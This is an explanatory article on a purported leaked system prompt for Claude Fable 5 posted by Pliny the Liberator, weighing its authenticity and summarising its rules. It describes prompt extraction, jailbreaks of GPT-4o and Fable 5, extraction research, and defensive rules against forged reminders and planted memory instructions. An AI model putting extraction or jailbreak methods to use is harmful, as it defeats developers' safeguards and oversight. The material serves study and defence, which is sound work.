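# The purported Claude Fable 5 system prompt posted by Pliny the Liberator

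## What was posted on 9 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the pseudonymous researcher Pliny the Liberator posted a text of about 120,000 characters on the social network X. Pliny presented it as the system prompt of Claude Fable 5, a large language model that the AI company Anthropic had released earlier that day. A system prompt is text that an application places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave and what it can use. Users do not normally see it.

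Anthropic did not supply the text. The post left open whether the text is genuine, what instructions it contains, how much of it was already public, whether disclosing it did any harm, and whether it is useful to people who run other models.

### The release and the post

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In its launch post, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model (a tier above its Claude Opus models in capability) that it had made safe for general use. Mythos 5 went only to approved partners, at first a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. In the system card, which covers the models' safety and testing, Anthropic describes them as "two configurations of a new large language model". Fable 5 has extra safeguards, which hand some requests, such as those on cybersecurity, to the older Claude Opus 4.8.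 Mythos 5 runs with some of those safeguards lifted.

Subscribers on Anthropic's paid plans could use Fable 5 from the first day. Copying a system prompt out of a running product takes little more than access to it.

Fortune's report of the launch, Beatrice Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026), is timestamped 1:00 p.m. in New York (17:00 UTC). The link-sharing site Digg had a record of Pliny's post by 22:44 UTC, so Pliny posted the text at most five hours and 44 minutes after Fortune's story, and perhaps much sooner. A user of the forum Hacker News submitted a link to the post under the title *Claude Fable 5's system prompt leaked* (rob), and a stored copy of that submission preserves Pliny's wording. The announcement reads "FABLE-5 SYS PROMPT LEAK" and gives the length as "a WHOPPING ~120,000 characters", and the text follows. Pliny also put the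 text in a repository named CL4R1T4S on GitHub, a site where programmers share files.

Some reports date the post to 10 June, and time zones probably account for most of these. The post went up at 22:44 UTC, when it was still 9 June in San Francisco and New York but already 10 June in Berlin and Beijing. *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, from the newsletter AlphaSignal, correctly places the post "within about a day" of the model's release but gives no exact date. *Claude Fable 5 System Prompt Leaked*, by Black & White Path, puts the release in "mid-June 2024", two years too early. Digg's record establishes the date of the post as 9 June. That date also fits AlphaSignal's account, in which Pliny posted a separate thread the next day claiming to have got Fable 5 past its safeguards.

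### Pliny and CL4R1T4S

Pliny was well known among people who test language models long before Fable 5. In 2024, VentureBeat profiled the owner of the same X account, @elder_plinius, as "Pliny the Prompter" in *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*. According to the profile, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at around 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and about four hours later, at 2:29 p.m., Pliny posted text that bypassed the model's restrictions. Anyone could paste it into ChatGPT until OpenAI closed the gap. The speed of the Fable 5 post was therefore not unusual for this account.

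CL4R1T4S (*claritas*, Latin for "clarity", with digits replacing some letters) is a public collection of system prompts and related instructions from AI products. It covers chat assistants and coding tools from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and smaller firms. Pliny justifies the collection on grounds of transparency, arguing that people who rely on these systems should be able to see what their makers have told them to do. The collection gives Pliny a reputation to lose, which makes an outright hoax less likely, but it is weaker evidence that any particular file is complete or correct in every line.

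### How the text spread

The post drew less attention in its first day or so than the later coverage suggests. The Hacker News submission had one point and no comments when a mirror of the site stored it on 10 June. By the evening of 11 June, a GitHub user had re-posted the text as *Mythos system prompt* (gsans, 2026). That title is wrong, since the first line of the copy is a heading that names Claude Fable 5. The mistake is easy to make because the two products are built on one model, but a reader who saw only this copy would think the prompt belonged to Mythos, the restricted model.

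The post *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier*, on the forum of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, linked to another copy of the prompt. This copy was in a new repository, which contained the "raw prompt" and a breakdown of its parts for people building their own AI agents. AlphaSignal attributes much of the speed of the prompt's later spread to Pliny's jailbreak posts the next day. If so, many readers saw the prompt and the jailbreak posts together, which may be one reason accounts of the episode tend to conflate them.

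All of these copies appear to derive from Pliny's file, so their agreement with one another is not evidence that the file matches what Anthropic wrote.

### The size of the file

The figure of 120,000 characters comes from Pliny's own announcement, and most later accounts repeat it. Five months later, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) compared it with the length of a much longer prompt from a later model, in *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了*. The Hugging Face post gives the file size as 120 kilobytes. The two figures agree, since plain English text takes up about one byte per character.

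AlphaSignal counts 1,585 lines, averaging about 76 characters each. Vasu Deo Sankrityayan, writing in July for the data-science site Analytics Vidhya, gives 3,826 lines for the copy described in *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* (2026). The difference may mean very little, because reformatting a file can double its line count without adding a word. Character counts are a safer measure for that reason. Sankrityayan may also have had a different or longer version, and a line count alone cannot rule that out.

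Developers usually measure prompts in tokens. A token is the unit in which a model reads text: a short word, a piece of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. English runs to about four characters per token, which gives a quick estimate:

120,000 characters ÷ 4 characters per token = 30,000 tokens

The reported count is a little lower, at over 27,000 tokens. That works out to about 4.4 characters per token (120,000 ÷ 27,000), well within the normal range. Different models split text differently, so the same file's token count varies by model. At six characters per word, including the space, the text is about 20,000 words long, or some 60 to 80 paperback pages.

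### What a system prompt is and how the model reads it

凤凰网 describes a system prompt as a set of prewritten factory rules that the company slips to the AI before every conversation. Sankrityayan similarly describes it as a hidden document, placed before the user's first message, that sets tone, format, refusals, tools, personality and limits.

When someone asks the Claude app what to use in place of buttermilk, the app sends the model a longer text that begins with the system prompt. The system prompt may include tool definitions, which are structured descriptions of functions the model can call, such as a web search, each with its name, purpose and inputs. Any stored user preferences come next, followed by the question. Short markers show where each part begins and who it comes from. The app turns the whole text into tokens, and the model answers by continuing the sequence one token at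 a time.

The model's context is all the text it is given when it produces a reply. In the buttermilk example, the context would hold about a dozen tokens of question and, if Pliny's text is accurate, more than 27,000 tokens of instructions. When the user asks a follow-up, the app sends everything again, including the first question and answer, because the model retains no text between replies. AlphaSignal gives Fable 5's context limit as one million tokens, so the posted text would fill a little under 3 per cent of it.

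The company's instructions and the user's words thus reach the model through the same channel. Developers train their models to give more weight to text marked as coming from the system. This works much of the time, but nothing in the model's design enforces it. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied how well this training holds up in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison, who summarised the paper on his blog, took from it the "bad news" that models cannot reliably tell their own privileged text from untrusted text typed by a user. The style of a passage, as well as its label, appears to affect how they treat it.

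The rules in a system prompt, such as the purported one Pliny posted, guide the model, so they make a behaviour more likely but do not guarantee it. Because the prompt is part of the model's context, the model can quote from it, just as it could quote from a contract the user had pasted in. Whether it will do so on request depends on its training and the prompt's instructions.

### Extraction, jailbreaks and break-ins

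A leak, a hack and a jailbreak are different events with different consequences for the company and the public, but news accounts of the episode use the terms almost interchangeably.

Extraction means getting a model to reveal the instructions in its context. If a customer asks a shop's chatbot what the shop told it to do, and the chatbot recites its instructions, the customer has extracted the prompt. Extracting the prompt doesn't change how the chatbot behaves.

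A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Pliny's GPT-4o post of May 2024 is an example, since the model's behaviour changed for anybody who used the same text. A jailbreak need not reveal hidden instructions. But extracting a prompt can also be a jailbreak if the developer has told the model to keep the prompt confidential, because the user has then got the model to break a rule.

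In a server break-in, an intruder might use an employee's stolen password to copy files from Anthropic's internal systems without ever talking to the model. The intruder could take far more than a prompt, perhaps customer records or the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Company information can also leak without anyone extracting a prompt from a public product. Nolan recalls that Fortune first reported the existence of the Mythos model in March 2026 after a data leak, months before the public could use it.

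As far as outsiders can tell, Pliny extracted the text posted on 9 June from a running product. The early accounts mention no intrusion at Anthropic, and the text is the kind that a model in the Claude app would have in its context. A copy of a system prompt extracted this way, rather than obtained from the developer, is a capture.

### Why "purported"

AlphaSignal attributes the description of the text to Pliny, writing that he posted "what he described as" the full system prompt. This means he claimed both that the text came from the prompt Anthropic was using and that nothing was missing. The first claim could be true without the second. Sankrityayan, for example, treats the text as real but calls it only "near-complete".

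A capture can be inaccurate without anyone being dishonest. A model that reproduces 20,000 words may skip a passage, paraphrase it, or fill a gap with plausible text. The person who assembles the result may add headings or change the order. The application may also send users different instructions depending on which features they have switched on, so accurate copies from two accounts could differ. AlphaSignal adds that the text appears to describe the chat app. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface or its coding tool, Claude Code, may be working with different instructions.

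The text's claimed origin therefore needs checking, though none of this is a reason to think that Pliny made the text up. Outsiders have an unusually good way to check it because Anthropic, as Willison observed earlier in 2026, is the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its own chat products.

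## Checking whether the text is genuine

The best evidence about the posted text is a page in Anthropic's own documentation. *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian-language edition of that page, gives the core system prompt that Claude Fable 5 receives on the Claude website and in the mobile apps. The prompt is in English, under a Russian heading and the date 9 June 2026. It is far shorter than the posted text but covers some of the same topics, so readers can compare the two. Most of what Pliny posted has no counterpart on Anthropic's page, and the next best check for that material is other people's captures of the prompt.

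### Where the two texts match

The best stand-in for Pliny's post is an early copy, *Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, which Kuberwastaken (2026) put on GitHub at 06:43 on 10 June. It includes some bracketed text that is missing from Digg's record of the post.

The two texts introduce the model in identical words. Both place Fable 5 in "a new Mythos-class model tier that sits above Claude Opus in capability" and add that it shares an underlying model with Mythos 5. A forger could have learned these facts on launch day, since Anthropic also called Fable 5 a Mythos-class model in its launch post, but could not have guessed the exact sentences.

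Small oddities shared by Anthropic's page and the copy are better evidence than shared facts. Both give the same four model names for developers, including "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001" with its date stamp, and both misspell PowerPoint as "Powerpoint". The rules on weapons, illicit drugs, malicious code and real public figures have the same wording and order. The long section on users' wellbeing also matches, including an instruction to recommend one eating-disorder helpline because another has closed. The only visible difference in that section is an apostrophe, which is curly on Anthropic's page and straight in the copy.

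Anthropic marks the start and end of each section with tags in angle brackets, while Pliny's file uses headings. Either Pliny or the model must have converted the tags, so the file is not an exact copy even where all the words match.

The published prompt is about 22,000 characters long, or 3,283 words by the count of the programmer Flavio Copes, in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*. If all of it appeared in the posted text, it would account for this share:

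22,000 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 18 per cent

The real overlap is smaller, because about 4,500 characters of the published prompt are missing from the posted text or appear there in other words. The largest piece is a block of child-safety rules, at roughly 2,700 characters. Two passages on product questions and recent events account for about 1,400 more, and a paragraph on reminders for the remaining 400. That leaves about 17,500 matching characters:

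17,500 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 15 per cent

Anthropic's page confirms roughly a seventh of what Pliny posted. It can't be used to check the other 100,000 or so characters, most of which concern tools and features.

### Differences that come from one user's settings

The published prompt has a placeholder for the current date. The posted text has "Tuesday, June 09, 2026" there, and again in an instruction about search queries. The app has to replace the placeholder before the model reads the prompt, so a capture should contain a real date. The zero before the 9 is typical of software. The date also fits the day of the post, and 9 June 2026 was a Tuesday. An editor could have typed all this in, but an unreplaced placeholder would have been more suspicious.

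The posted text also contains a notice that Claude has no memories of the user because the user has not turned on memory. This notice describes a single account's settings, so a forger would have had little reason to include it, and a model inventing a generic prompt would be unlikely to produce it. Anthropic's page has no memory section, though it lists memory among the features that people can turn on and off.

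Web search explains two further differences, since the posted instructions suit an account with search switched on and the published ones suit an account without it. In the published prompt, Claude has no access to documentation. If someone asks how many messages a subscriber can send, it should say it doesn't know and point to the support site. If someone asks about recent news, it should give what it knew at the end of January 2026 and suggest turning on web search. The posted text has Claude look up product questions in Anthropic's documentation and search for current events "without asking permission".

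Anthropic most likely keeps separate wordings for accounts with and without search. A model that paraphrases loosely may lose a qualification, but it is unlikely to change "suggest that the user enable search" to "search at once" in two separate sections and get the details right both times. A human editor could have made the changes with some care, but would have had no obvious motive.

A paragraph on advertising, found only in the posted text, is harder to explain. It states that Anthropic's products carry no advertisements but that developers who build on Claude may show them, so Claude should call "Claude products" ad-free, not "Claude". It ends with an instruction to read Anthropic's policy on the web, which works only with search switched on, so this paragraph too may belong to the search version. But the rest of it would be just as useful without search, and it is odd that Anthropic's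 page has none of it.

The model seems unlikely to have invented the paragraph, because it gives the address of *Claude is a space to think*, a post Anthropic published in February 2026, after the model's January knowledge cutoff. Pliny had no evident reason to add a passage that flatters Anthropic. The best guess is that versions of the prompt differ, but nothing on Anthropic's page confirms this.

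### The missing child-safety rules

The most serious difference is that the posted text omits a long block of child-safety rules. On Anthropic's page, the section on refusals opens with a sentence about discussing almost any topic factually, followed by these rules under a label that includes the word "critical". The posted text goes directly from the opening sentence to the next general rule, with no gap or note to mark the omission.

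The block is missing from Kuberwastaken's copy as well as Digg's, so Digg did not cut it, although Digg did lose other text. It was probably missing from Pliny's file from the start.

A product setting is a poor explanation for the missing child-safety rules. The published prompt singles them out for "special attention and care", so Anthropic has no obvious reason to remove them for an ordinary adult account and is unlikely to switch them off along with web search or memory. They also appear in another capture of the same model's prompt, which Sankrityayan described in July.

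The remaining explanations are that the model omitted the block or that Pliny cut it. Under one of the missing rules, when Claude declines something on child-safety grounds, it should state the principle and not explain what triggered the refusal. A model following that rule could well leave out the whole block when reciting its instructions, though the other capture shows that this doesn't always happen. Pliny may also have removed the block, perhaps to avoid posting material on that subject, but there is no direct sign of this. An omission by the model is somewhat more likely, since the file is otherwise so full.

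Either way, Pliny was wrong to describe the file as the full prompt. A reader who had only the posted text might conclude that Anthropic gives Claude no detailed instructions on child safety in the app, when in fact it does.

### The reworded passage on reminders

Both texts say that Anthropic may add reminders to a conversation, for example after a safety classifier (a separate AI system that checks requests and answers) flags something, and both list the same six reminders. The next paragraph in each text warns that users can forge such messages. It is 74 words long on Anthropic's page and 47 in the posted text, but the meaning is nearly the same. Both versions say that real reminders never loosen Claude's restrictions, so Claude should be wary of any message that would loosen them.

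No product feature seems to depend on this paragraph, so a difference in settings is unlikely. A person would also have little reason to trim one paragraph and leave 17,500 characters alone. But a model reciting a long text can easily compress a wordy paragraph while keeping its sense. The sentence just before the list has also lost a word, with "The current set is" becoming "The current set", which looks like the same kind of compression.

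Anthropic may also have changed the paragraph. It revised its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June, two days after the launch, and listed the corrections in a changelog at the front. The prompt page has no changelog, but Anthropic usually records changes to its prompts. For example, Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that the page for an older model, Haiku 4.5, has the original prompt and a later revision, each dated. An unrecorded change to Fable 5's prompt is therefore possible but not the most likely explanation.

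If another capture had the same 47 words, they would almost certainly be Anthropic's. Sankrityayan mentions the warning about forged reminders but paraphrases it, so that account doesn't show whether the wording matches.

### How a model misquotes or invents a prompt

A model reciting its instructions one token at a time can make mistakes even when they are in its context, and the result reads as smoothly as a correct copy. It may jump from one paragraph to a similar one further down, merge two rules, or finish a familiar phrase the way it has seen most often.

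A model can also invent a prompt outright. Anthropic has published Claude's system prompts since 2024, and many captures are online, so a newer model was probably trained on many of them. It could write a convincing Claude prompt from memory even with little or nothing in its context, so a plausible style is poor evidence that a capture is real.

The posted text names Opus 4.8 and gives its developer name correctly. Copes dates that model's prompt to May 2026, but Fable 5's reliable knowledge ends in January 2026. Fable 5 is unlikely to have learned these details in its main training, so they were probably in its context. This makes it less likely that the model invented the text, but a human forger could have copied the details from public pages.

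*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Yiming Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Daphne Ippolito, 2024) examines the same problem using known prompts. It reports tests of 11 models on prompts from three sources, with each recovered text scored against the original. The paper also describes a second model, trained to estimate without the original whether a recovery is correct, based on several attempts at the same prompt. A real prompt is the same every time, so accurate attempts converge on it, while invented text tends to vary.

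Agreement between repeated attempts to extract the prompt is good evidence that the words are real, but much weaker evidence that none are missing, because a model may skip the same sensitive passage every time. Pliny posted one finished text, and outsiders cannot see how many attempts went into it or how closely they agreed.

*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025), by Roman Levin and colleagues, describes a later method for testing a suspected prompt without needing the model to recite anything. They run a model with the suspected prompt and compare its answers with those from the product under investigation. A statistical test then estimates whether both sets of answers could have come from the same prompt. They found that even small changes to a prompt altered the answers enough to detect.

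Somebody could test the posted text by giving it to Fable 5 as a system prompt through Anthropic's API and comparing the answers with those from the Claude app. The test could fail even if every word of the prompt were right, because the app also supplies working tools, and a mismatch in those could change the answers. A failure also would not show which passage was wrong.

Some parts are simpler to check because they describe features that users can test. The posted text includes instructions for storing data from artifacts, the small apps and documents that Claude can build beside a chat. It lists four storage functions and limits the names of stored items to under 200 characters. A user with access to these features could build an artifact and see whether the functions work as described. If they did, that would confirm that the feature is real, but not that the posted wording is Anthropic's.

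Comparing the posted text with the part of the prompt on Anthropic's page also gives a rough error rate. About 2,700 of the 22,000 published characters (12 per cent) are missing from the post, and about 400 (2 per cent) are reworded. At the same rates, the posted version of the unpublished part would omit some 14,000 characters and reword about 2,000. These estimates are loose because they are based on one omission and one rewording. If the child-safety block is missing because of its subject, the tool definitions may be much more complete. They could also be worse, since a model can easily lose its place in long lists of similar definitions.

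### Copies and separate captures

The early copies by Kuberwastaken and gsans share mistakes with Pliny's file. Both lack the child-safety block, and both have the same 47-word paragraph on reminders, the same date and the same notice that memory is off. Two people capturing the prompt separately would be unlikely to produce that combination, so the two copies and Pliny's file count as a single source.

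The capture that Sankrityayan described is a better candidate for a second. It surfaced in June in system_prompts_leaks, a public collection kept by the GitHub user asgeirtj. It has 3,826 lines, against 1,585 for Pliny's file. Formatting could explain the difference in length, but the contents differ too. The capture uses tags like those on Anthropic's page, while Pliny's file uses headings. It includes the child-safety rules. Instead of the notice that memory is off, it has a long section on how Claude should use memories, as one would expect from an account with memory on. It opens with a budget of 190,000 tokens, which Pliny's file doesn't mention. That is far below Fable 5's limit of one million tokens, but an app may well allow a conversation fewer tokens than the model can handle.

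The two captures also share material that Anthropic has not published. Both have the same odd rule near the top, that Claude must never produce a certain kind of voice-note block. Two people are unlikely to have invented this independently. Both captures also appear to contain a strict limit on quotations from sources. Sankrityayan gives it as fewer than 15 words. BestHub's *Best Practices for Building Long‑Running Claude Fable 5 Agents*, which links to Pliny's file, gives it as 15 characters. That would allow only about three words, so BestHub has probably misstated the rule.

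The second capture may not be wholly independent, because whoever prepared it could have read Pliny's file first or filled gaps from Anthropic's page. The child-safety rules are therefore weak evidence of a separate capture, since anyone could have pasted them in. The memory section and the token budget are stronger evidence, because they could not have come from either source. The second capture is probably a separate one, from an account with different settings.

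*What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) provides a test of the accuracy of asgeirtj's collection by comparing the Fable 5 prompt with the collection's capture of its successor. Two of the Fable 5 passages it quotes, on lists and on users' wellbeing, match Anthropic's page for Fable 5. Two others, on sensitive information and on how many searches to run, are not on that page and so must come from a capture.

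Breunig also found that the later prompt had dropped the rules against encouraging users to keep talking to Claude, and had gained a rule against words such as "honestly". Willison had found the same two changes five days earlier by comparing Anthropic's official pages. The captures therefore reproduced changes that Anthropic had made, which supports the collection, although this comparison tests only the part that Anthropic publishes.

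The number of articles about the captures adds very little evidence that the text is genuine. GreenNode, for example, built a case study on asgeirtj's file and said it had not tried to verify it. The collection had more than 53,000 stars on GitHub at the time, but stars only show that people find it interesting.

### Whether the post came before Anthropic's page

The match is stronger evidence if Pliny's text appeared before the published prompt. A forger would then have had to guess some 17,500 characters exactly, which is impossible in practice, so the match would all but prove that Pliny's text came from the product or from inside Anthropic. If the published prompt was already online, a forger could have copied those characters from it.

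A standard formula for weighing evidence makes the difference clear:

odds that the text is genuine, after seeing the match = odds before × (chance of a match if genuine ÷ chance of a match if forged)

With the page online, a competent forgery would match about as well as a real capture, so the match alone barely changes the odds that the text is genuine. A match would greatly raise those odds if there were no page to copy, because a forgery would then almost never match.

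The order of publication is unclear. Anthropic's page is dated 9 June but gives no time, and the date may refer to the prompt rather than the page. Willison's public archive of the prompts has a dated entry for each version, but those dates cannot show when a text went online because Willison assigned them afterwards to match Anthropic's.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 (Willison, 2026) gives a rough guide to how quickly it publishes system prompts. By 18 April, Willison was working with the published prompts in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (2026) and used them to write detailed notes on the new one, so Anthropic took at most two days to publish it. At that pace, the Fable 5 prompt would have been online by 11 June, but it could have gone up before or after Pliny's post on the evening of 9 June.

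An archived copy of Anthropic's prompts page from that day might settle it. The copy may be under the older address, because Anthropic kept all its prompts on one page until some time before September, when Willison noticed that each model had its own page.

Anthropic's page may have appeared before Pliny's post, so the case for a genuine capture has to rest on other features. Someone forging a prompt from the official page would most naturally have pasted in all of it, but Pliny's text lacks one conspicuous block and shortens one minor paragraph. It also contains the memory notice, the voice-note rule and search-based versions of two passages, none of which a forger could have copied from that page. The short time since the launch is weaker evidence than it seems, because a language model could draft 100,000 characters of plausible tool instructions in minutes. The voice-note rule is stronger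 evidence, because it also appears in asgeirtj's capture.

### What Anthropic has said about it

VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the posted prompt as authentic, complete or current. The other accounts of the text don't include a confirmation either. VPNCentral advises readers to treat the claimed leak with care because unofficial copies can be incomplete, altered, outdated or mixed with text from other products.

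That advice is sound for the tool definitions but too cautious for the core. Anthropic has never confirmed Pliny's file, but it has published about 17,500 characters of the same text under its own name, which confirms those passages at least as well as a statement to a reporter would. VPNCentral's list of firmly established facts doesn't take the published prompt into account.

Anthropic's silence about the prompt is weak evidence, since companies often decline to comment on leaked material whether or not it is real. It may slightly favour the text being genuine, because Anthropic was willing to dispute other material Pliny posted. According to VPNCentral, Anthropic responded to Pliny's separate jailbreak claims by telling the trade publication SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not generated some of the outputs Pliny shared. There is no report that Anthropic disputed the prompt, but SecurityWeek's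 story was about the jailbreak, and perhaps nobody asked about the prompt.

Willison's September post gives some indirect support for the file's overall layout. Willison asked Fable 5's successor about a tool for ending conversations, which the newer published prompt no longer mentions. The model's answer gave detailed rules for the tool and listed the core prompt first, followed by blocks for memory, search, artifacts, file creation and other features. Pliny's file also starts with the core prompt, followed by the memory notice and then the instructions on storage for artifacts. A model's account of its own context can be wrong, and this one concerns a later version, so it supports the layout of the posted text but not its wording.

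### A verdict for each part

| Part of the posted text | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most rules on products, refusals, tone, wellbeing and political balance (about 17,500 characters) | Same words on Anthropic's page | Confirmed |
| Current date | Fills a placeholder on Anthropic's page | Confirmed in form |
| Warning about forged reminders | Same meaning on Anthropic's page, different wording | Substance confirmed, wording unverified |
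| Rule against voice-note blocks | Also near the top of asgeirtj's capture | Supported by another capture |
| Instructions to search for recent facts | Similar instructions in asgeirtj's capture | Supported by another capture, wording unverified |
| Notice that memory is off | Fits the account settings; the other capture has a longer memory section | Plausible, wording unverified |
| Paragraph on advertising | Appears only in Pliny's file and copies of it | Unverified |
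| Tool definitions and artifact storage | Other capture covers tools and artifacts | Existence of such sections supported, wording unverified |
| Claim that the text is the full prompt | Child-safety rules are missing | Contradicted by Anthropic's page |

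## What the text tells Claude to do

Roughly the first sixth of the posted text covers conduct, such as what Claude should refuse and how it should talk to people in distress. The rest covers features of the Claude app and the tools behind them, and almost none of this material is in Anthropic's published prompt. In the complete copy that gsans re-posted, the text goes from conduct to memory, storage, outside services, files, web search, images and tool definitions, in that order, and then states that the assistant is Claude and that Anthropic made it. That is a strange place for an introduction, and Pliny or the model may have moved it.

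The file starts with a rule against voice-note blocks, which applies even when earlier messages contain them. Language models tend to copy the format of earlier messages, so the rule probably exists to stop Claude from imitating ones that a voice feature produced.

### Rules of conduct

Nearly all the conduct rules also appear on Anthropic's page, so their wording is reliable. Claude should not give technical details that would help someone build a weapon, even if the information is already public or the person may be a researcher. The aim is for the same request to get the same answer however the user frames it. Claude should also decline to give doses or combinations for illegal drugs, even to someone who wants to use them more safely, but it should still give information that could save a life.

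The wellbeing rules take up more space than any other part of the conduct section. Under one rule, Claude should not give a person's feelings a clinical name that the person has not used. If a user writes that they have barely got out of bed for a month, Claude can talk about that and suggest a doctor, but it should not call it depression. Claude has only the user's account and cannot check it. Under another rule, once a user shows signs of an eating disorder, Claude should spend the rest of the conversation giving no specific numbers or plans for food or exercise. If that user later asks for a running schedule, Claude would not include distances. This will sometimes frustrate users who are well, which Anthropic evidently accepts.

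If a user asks for an essay in favour of a wealth tax, Claude should write the best case that supporters would make, present it as theirs and finish with the opposing arguments, even if it agrees with the essay. It can decline to share its opinion on a live political dispute or to give a one-word verdict on a controversial figure. Anthropic seems to want a model that helps people on every side without nudging them towards one.

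The text tells Claude to write ordinary prose by default and never to use bullet points when it turns down a request, because the extra care "helps soften the blow". *The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier* lists this rule as one of three lessons for people building their own AI agents.

When someone criticises Claude, it should admit real mistakes and fix them without grovelling. This rule is meant to stop Claude from apologising repeatedly and giving up a correct answer because the user is angry. If the person becomes abusive, Claude should stay polite and give one warning, after which it may use a tool to end the conversation. Willison noticed that Anthropic dropped the part about ending conversations from Fable 5.1.

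The section on the knowledge cutoff differs from Anthropic's page because it assumes that Claude can search the web. It tells Claude to search even for questions that sound settled, such as whether a given country is a democracy, if the user asks them in the present tense. Without searching, Claude could present facts from January as current in June.

### Memory

The only text about memory in Pliny's file is a two-line notice that the feature exists but is off for this user. If the user asks what they discussed last week, Claude can explain that it doesn't remember earlier chats, and why. Without the notice, it might make up past conversations or deny that Claude has a memory feature.

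Claude gets far more instructions when an account has memory on, judging by Sankrityayan's summary of the other capture. It must avoid phrases like "based on your data", so that it brings up a remembered fact the way a colleague would. It should also ignore orders planted in stored notes, such as one to always agree with the user, because a note saved once could otherwise skew every later chat. Users can edit their memories, and the feature is off in incognito chats. A drawback of banning such phrases is that a user who doesn't notice Claude relying on an old conversation has less chance to correct a wrong or outdated detail.

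### Storage for small apps

An artifact normally loses its data when the user closes it. The storage instructions apply when someone wants an app that keeps data between sessions, such as a journal, a habit tracker or a leaderboard. The app saves each piece of data under a name, called a key, and uses the same key to get it back. Each key can hold up to five megabytes of text.

Claude has to decide whether the data is personal, so that only one user can see it, or shared with everyone who uses the app. If it is shared, Claude must warn users that others will see what they enter, so that they don't unknowingly make private information public.

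A second group of rules concerns speed, because the app limits how often an artifact can use the storage. One example is a board of 48 by 48 pixels. If Claude stored every pixel under its own key, loading the picture would take this many requests:

48 × 48 = 2,304

Storing the whole board under one key takes a single request, but each save overwrites the one before it. If two people change a shared board at the same moment, one of them loses their work. The text mentions this limit but doesn't connect it to its advice about combining data. Its leaderboard example avoids the problem by giving each player a separate key.

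The storage instructions also contradict themselves, first stating that a request for a missing key returns an empty result and later warning that it causes an error. An app built on the first description could crash when first opened, because nothing has been saved yet. A different part of the file forbids artifacts from using the browser's own storage and recommends keeping data in memory for the session, without mentioning the storage functions. Perhaps different teams wrote the two parts, or Anthropic added the storage functions later without revising the older warning.

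### Suggesting outside services

Claude can connect to other companies' apps through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools and data. The posted text calls these links connectors. Its instructions for them apply when a user asks for something a connector might do, such as finding a hike or checking for a reply to an email. They do not apply when a user asks which backpack to buy, because that user wants an opinion.

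If a suitable work tool, such as a calendar, is already connected, Claude should use it. Otherwise, it should search a directory of connectors. If the search finds something relevant, Claude must show the user the options as buttons and wait. If it finds nothing, Claude should open a web browser at the most useful address it can work out.

The text sets stricter rules for consumer services such as ride-hailing, food delivery and restaurant booking. Claude must not choose among them for the user, even if one is already connected. Someone who needs a ride in 20 minutes still gets a list of options, on the reasoning that choosing takes one tap. Claude can go straight to a service only if the user named it, just picked it, used it earlier for the same purpose or left standing instructions. It should not bring up shopping services unless the user names one.

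These rules guard against Claude steering users to companies they didn't ask for. Users would find it hard to tell such a choice from an advertisement, even if no company had paid for it, and the same file has Claude describe Anthropic's products as free of advertising. The text also tells Claude to sound like a helpful person who has noticed a useful tool, "Not like a salesperson", and not to repeat a suggestion that the user ignored.

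Under one of the rules against pressure, Claude should not withhold an answer to get someone to connect a service, but the definition of the tool that displays the options has Claude end its turn after showing the buttons, without giving a general answer. Someone who only wanted the name of a good trail would have to choose "None of these" before getting an answer.

### Web search

The text tells Claude to search when an answer may have changed since its training, such as the name of Disney's chief executive, but not when the answer can't have changed, as with Pythagoras's theorem or the signing of the US Constitution. Claude should search even for facts that rarely change, because a post that changes hands only once in ten years may have done so last month, and Claude would have no way of knowing without a search.

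The most emphatic search rule covers names that Claude doesn't recognise. If a question depends on an unfamiliar film, game, book, product or sports event, Claude must look it up before answering, even if the user only wants an opinion. This includes a new book by an author Claude knows. The text describes the trade-off as "Searching costs seconds. Confabulating costs the user's trust." Models often make up something plausible when asked about an unfamiliar title.

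Claude should match its effort to the question. It should use a tool once for a simple fact, three to five times for a medium task, and five to ten times for deeper research, although a later passage raises the upper figure to 15. If a task would need 20 or more uses, Claude should suggest the app's separate Research feature. These numbers discourage Claude from answering a hard question from one web page or running a long, expensive search for an easy fact. For questions about a user's own company, Claude should try connected sources such as Google Drive before the public web.

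The text tells Claude to prefer original sources to sites that summarise them, and generally to accept surprising news, such as the unexpected death of a public figure. A model whose knowledge stops in January might otherwise reject true reports from June because they conflict with what it learned. Claude should be more sceptical of topics that attract conspiracy theories and of product recommendations, where many pages exist mainly to rank well in search engines. It must not help users find extremist material, even in archives. If someone asks it to identify a person in a photograph, it must leave names out of its search queries.

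The text tells Claude to use image search wherever pictures would help, even when answering a question about when the Eiffel Tower was built. Claude should request three or four images at a time, though the tool's definition allows five. The text forbids searches for many kinds of image, including film stills, Disney characters and celebrity photographs.

### Limits on quotation

When Claude answers from search results, it must keep each quotation under 15 words and quote each source only once. Everything else must be in its own words. It may not quote song lyrics or poems at all, and it may not retell an article point by point in the original order. These limits override everything except safety, including the user's wishes.

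The 15-word limit appears in seven places, often in capital letters. Prompt writers tend to repeat a rule when a model keeps breaking it, so Claude probably did not follow this one reliably when it appeared only once. The stated purpose is to protect writers and publishers and to keep users out of legal trouble. The text also tells Claude to check that its summary could not replace the original, since readers who get the full substance of an article from a chatbot have little reason to visit the publisher's site.

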